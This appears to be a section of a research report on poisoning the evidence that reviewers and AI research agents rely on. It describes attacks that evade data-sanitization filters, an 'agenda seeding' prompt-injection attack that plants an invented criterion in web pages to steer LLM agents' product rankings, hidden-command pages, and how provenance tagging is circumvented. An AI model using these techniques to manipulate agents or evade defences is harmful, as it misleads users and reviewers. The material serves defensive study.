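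- Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a problem that a learner can solve against an oblivious adversary who adds data, but not against an adaptive one, however large the sample. They call the problem somewhat contrived. It doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because it allows infinitely many possible values.

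Blanc and Valiant also conclude that hiding a dataset from the adversary adds little robustness. Reviewers lose little by not hiding theirs, since most of the honest studies are published anyway.

### Knowing the defence

Machine-learning researchers have learned that a filter tested only against careless attacks can give false confidence. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied classifiers that discard unusual training examples before learning from the rest. Their five filters measured things like an example's distance from the centre of its class or from its nearest neighbours. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters.

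Their own attacks used optimisation to find the false examples that would do the most damage while staying within every filter's limits. The attacks also placed many of the false examples at almost the same point, so that each had close neighbours and looked normal. With 3% false data, the error of a spam filter rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of film reviews rose from 12% to 29%.

Masking works in the same way, and two identical studies are enough in the ten-trial example. If each reports a standard error of 0.10, their deleted residuals under DerSimonian-Laird pooling rise with the effect they report but level off at about 1.79, below the cut-off of 1.96. Two studies reporting an absurd effect of 10 would therefore pass the check, although anyone who looked at the forest plot would notice them.

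The attacks by Koh and colleagues failed on one dataset, which contained handwritten ones and sevens. Earlier work had proved that no attack with 3% false data could do much damage there, because two of the filters limited where a false example could lie. The proof covered every attack within those limits, including those not yet invented, but it depended on the amount of false data. With 30% false data, a different attack raised the error by 39 percentage points.

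These experiments used simple linear classifiers, and researchers have since developed defences with provable guarantees, such as the voting scheme of Deep Partition Aggregation. Studies of research agents still rarely test defences against informed adversaries. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 14 evaluated a defence, and almost none of those designed an attack to beat it.

The provenance audit has the same gap. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced adversary might run several different attacks at once, which they did not test. The audit relied most on disagreement with other datasets, so an adversary's obvious response would be to upload several doctored datasets that agree with each other.

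An adversary could also target topics on which an agent is worse at spotting manipulation. Across runs with and without defences, Claude Code identified deliberate manipulation in 63% of runs on AI and motivation but 30% of those on hiring. Codex did so in 57% of runs on hiring and 30% of those on traffic stops. These figures are imprecise because each comes from 30 runs, but an adversary who knew which agent a reviewer used could test attacks on it beforehand.

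### Changing the criterion

Luo and colleagues also designed an attack called agenda seeding, in which the adversary invents a new criterion on which its preferred answer wins and persuades the agent that the criterion matters. This lets the adversary avoid arguing over which answer is right.

They tested it offline on 20 consumer product categories, with five invented brands in each. In each category, one brand was clearly the best on the usual criteria, and the attacker's brand ranked third. The attacker could add three web pages. One was an ordinary buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but added that an overlooked measure, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations, mattered more than the specifications. It didn't mention the attacker's brand. The other two pages described the invented measure and reported that the attacker's brand led on it by a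 wide margin.

The experiment consisted of 3,520 research runs with Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. Without an attack, the models always chose the best brand. With agenda seeding, they ranked the attacker's brand first in 16% of reports when the topic had 18 honest pages and in 28% when it had six. Three pages that simply praised the attacker's brand succeeded in 0% of runs with 18 honest pages and 6% with six. Adding a hidden command to those pages changed the rates to 5% and 1%, respectively.

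The models differed more in how they used the invented measure than in whether they mentioned it. DeepSeek included the measure in every report but ranked the attacker's brand first in only 2.5% of runs on well-covered topics and 7.5% on sparse ones. Qwen ranked the brand first in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs, respectively.

The next table shows how four defences performed with Qwen and DeepSeek, averaged over both levels of coverage.

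| Defence | Best brand chosen, no attack | Attacker's brand first, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% |
| Filter for hidden commands | 100% | 20.0% |
| Root Query Anchoring | 100% | 20.0% |
| Prompt to cross-check sources | 86.2% | 8.8% |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% |

The attack contained no hidden commands for the filter to detect. This version of Root Query Anchoring discarded follow-up searches that strayed too far from the original question. It removed only 39% of the searches for the invented measure, along with 9% of ordinary searches. Prompting the agents to cross-check sources worked better, but partly because they more often declined to name a winner.

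Luo and colleagues propose their own defense, provenance tagging. When an agent searches for a concept that only one website has mentioned so far, a program labels the resulting pages as single-source and instructs the agent not to treat them as decisive. This did not reduce the quality of ordinary reports, and it stopped some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

They then attacked their own defence by replacing one of the other two pages with a second buying guide on a different website. Two sites now mentioned the measure, so it no longer looked like a single-source idea. The attacker's brand came first in 18.8% of runs without tagging and 17.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The attacker needed no extra pages and almost no extra effort to get around the defence.

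The experiment used a small artificial web, a basic search engine and a simple agent, so its success rates don't apply to commercial products. The failure of tagging applies more widely, because an adversary can always set up another website.

In a medical review, the invented criterion could be a new outcome. Suppose ten honest trials find that a drug doesn't reduce pain. An adversary argues in one paper that a new "recovery index" matters more, and publishes two false trials that report a large benefit on it. No honest trial measures the index, so if the agent adopts it, the contamination fraction is 100% and the adversary can choose the median. The benefit still couldn't get a deletion certificate for m = 3, because removing three studies would leave none.

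To prevent this, the reviewer has to fix the outcome in advance as well as the searches. On sparse topics, agents found the pages about the invented measure in their first round of searches in 82% of runs, so fixing the searches alone is not enough.

### A living review under repeated injection

An adversary of a living review gets repeated chances and regular feedback. The theorems on adaptive and oblivious adversaries don't cover this situation. Blanc and colleagues point out that research on online settings uses "adaptive" in a different sense, for adversaries who respond to a method's past behaviour.

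A hypothetical living review begins with ten honest trials of a treatment that has no effect. Each month, one honest trial and two injected ones appear, and all three pass screening. After t months, the review contains 10 + t honest trials and 2t injected ones. The table gives the approximate maximum bias of the median, using the formula for large pools with σ = 0.20.

| Month | Honest | Injected | Share false | Largest bias of the median |
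|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 15% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 32% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 16 | 12 | 43% | 0.23 |
| 9 | 19 | 18 | 49% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 50% | no limit |
| 11 | 21 | 22 | 51% | no limit |

The median loses its bound in month 10, when false studies equal honest ones in number, and false studies are the majority from month 11. If an effect of 0.10 would be enough for doctors to use the treatment, the adversary could succeed by month 3. An adversary who watches the published estimate can stop paying for forgeries once it reaches 0.10, and resume only if new honest trials bring it back down.

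In the long run, the relative rates matter more than the starting number. If r false and h honest studies arrive each month, the false share approaches r/(r + h), which is two-thirds here. The median's bias stays bounded only if r is smaller than h. If better screening cut the injections to one every two months, the false share would approach one-third and the largest bias about 0.13, and running the review longer would not reduce that bias.

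Some theory for data that arrive over time assumes much less contamination. *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (2022) allows an adversary to inspect and replace any data, but requires the corrupted share to stay below one-sixteenth at all times. In the living review, that would mean fewer than one false study for every 15 honest ones, a limit the example exceeds in the first month.

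#### Certificates that need updating

A deletion certificate with m fixed at 3 loses its guarantee in month 2, when there are four false studies. If the reviewer raises m by two each month, the guarantee still holds after false studies become the majority.

The certificate becomes much less useful, though. In month 5, the reviewer has to allow for ten false studies among 25. Even if all 25 results looked like honest ones with the same precision, the true effect would have to be about 0.23 for an even chance of certification, whereas an ordinary test of the first ten trials needs only 0.12.

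Repeated updates also weaken the guarantee. A certificate with α = 0.025 has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong at any one update, but the chance of at least one false certificate over 12 monthly updates could be as high as 30%. Dividing α by the number of planned updates, to about 0.002, keeps the chance of any false certificate during the year to at most 2.5%.

#### What the published results reveal

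A living review has to report which studies it excluded, which helps an adversary learn its rules. Suppose the review rejects any effect above a secret limit somewhere between 0 and 2. Each month, the adversary can submit two forgeries whose effects divide the remaining range into thirds, then see from the exclusions which third contains the limit. After five monthly updates, the adversary knows the limit to within 0.01. The rejected forgeries cost money and might expose their source, but keeping the limit secret protects the review for only a few months.

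Receiving repeated reports from the same sources can also help the reviewer if the sources are identifiable. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) considers a fixed group of sensors that report in every round, where an adversary controls a small share of the sensors. The method must commit to an estimate in each round. By using each sensor's history, it keeps the total error over T rounds within a factor of about log T of what the best methods could achieve with all the data at once.

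A review could use this approach only for groups or hospitals that contribute repeatedly and whose identity it can confirm.

#### Using dates instead of numbers

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) propose limiting when an attack takes place instead of how many false items it contains. They assume that an adversary can choose when to post an item but can't backdate it. Their method trains a model on each period's data and takes a vote among the most recent models. If 12 models, each trained on only one month's data, all agree, an attack that began within the last five months can't change the result, however many false items it adds.

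Few medical questions attract enough trials for a separate analysis each month. A reviewer could instead exclude every study that has been public for less than a year. In the example, the pool would contain only the ten original trials for the first 12 months of the attack. The false studies would then start to enter, and would become the majority in month 23 instead of month 11.

The delay protects the review only if someone uses the time to investigate new studies. It also postpones genuine discoveries, so it would be sensible to publish both a delayed main result and an up-to-date provisional one. Each study's date has to come from a preprint server, journal or registry, because a forger can write any date in the paper itself.

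### Bounds for every set of studies and checks on appearance

A bound that holds for every set of m false studies still holds when the adversary knows the honest studies and the defence, because the bound already covers the best possible attack. A method that recognises false studies by their appearance has no such guarantee, since an informed adversary can change how the studies look.

This distinction has two complications. First, a check on appearance can be part of a bound if its limits are fixed in advance. Suppose a reviewer weights all studies equally and rejects any effect outside −1 to 1. Three false studies among 13 can then move the mean of the ten-trial example by at most 0.23, whatever they report. The rule limits the false studies' influence without identifying them. A cut-off calculated from the contaminated pool, like the one for deleted residuals, provides no such limit.

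These bounds also depend on screening and attestation to keep the number of false studies within m, especially in a living review.

The table applies this to each defence. "Yes" means that the guarantee holds as long as the assumption does.

| Defence | Main assumption | Adversary knows the honest studies | Adversary knows the defence | Adversary watches and keeps injecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
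| Outlier and influence diagnostics | False results look unlike the rest | No | No | No |
| Equal-weight median | Honest studies stay in the pool and outnumber false ones | Yes | Yes | Only while false studies remain a minority |
| Deletion certificate | At most m studies are false, and the honest ones are a fair sample | Yes | Yes | Only if m keeps pace and α allows for repeated updates |
| Isolated voting | At most m false texts reach the list, and each text can answer the question alone | Yes | Yes, for a single fixed search | No, if m stays fixed or earlier reading steers later searches |
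| Screening for trustworthiness | False studies fail the checks | No guarantee | No, unless each forgery remains costly | No, unless the cost keeps injections rarer than honest studies |
| Provenance audit | Outside evidence contradicts the false data | No guarantee | Untested, and false corroboration is a likely weakness | Untested |
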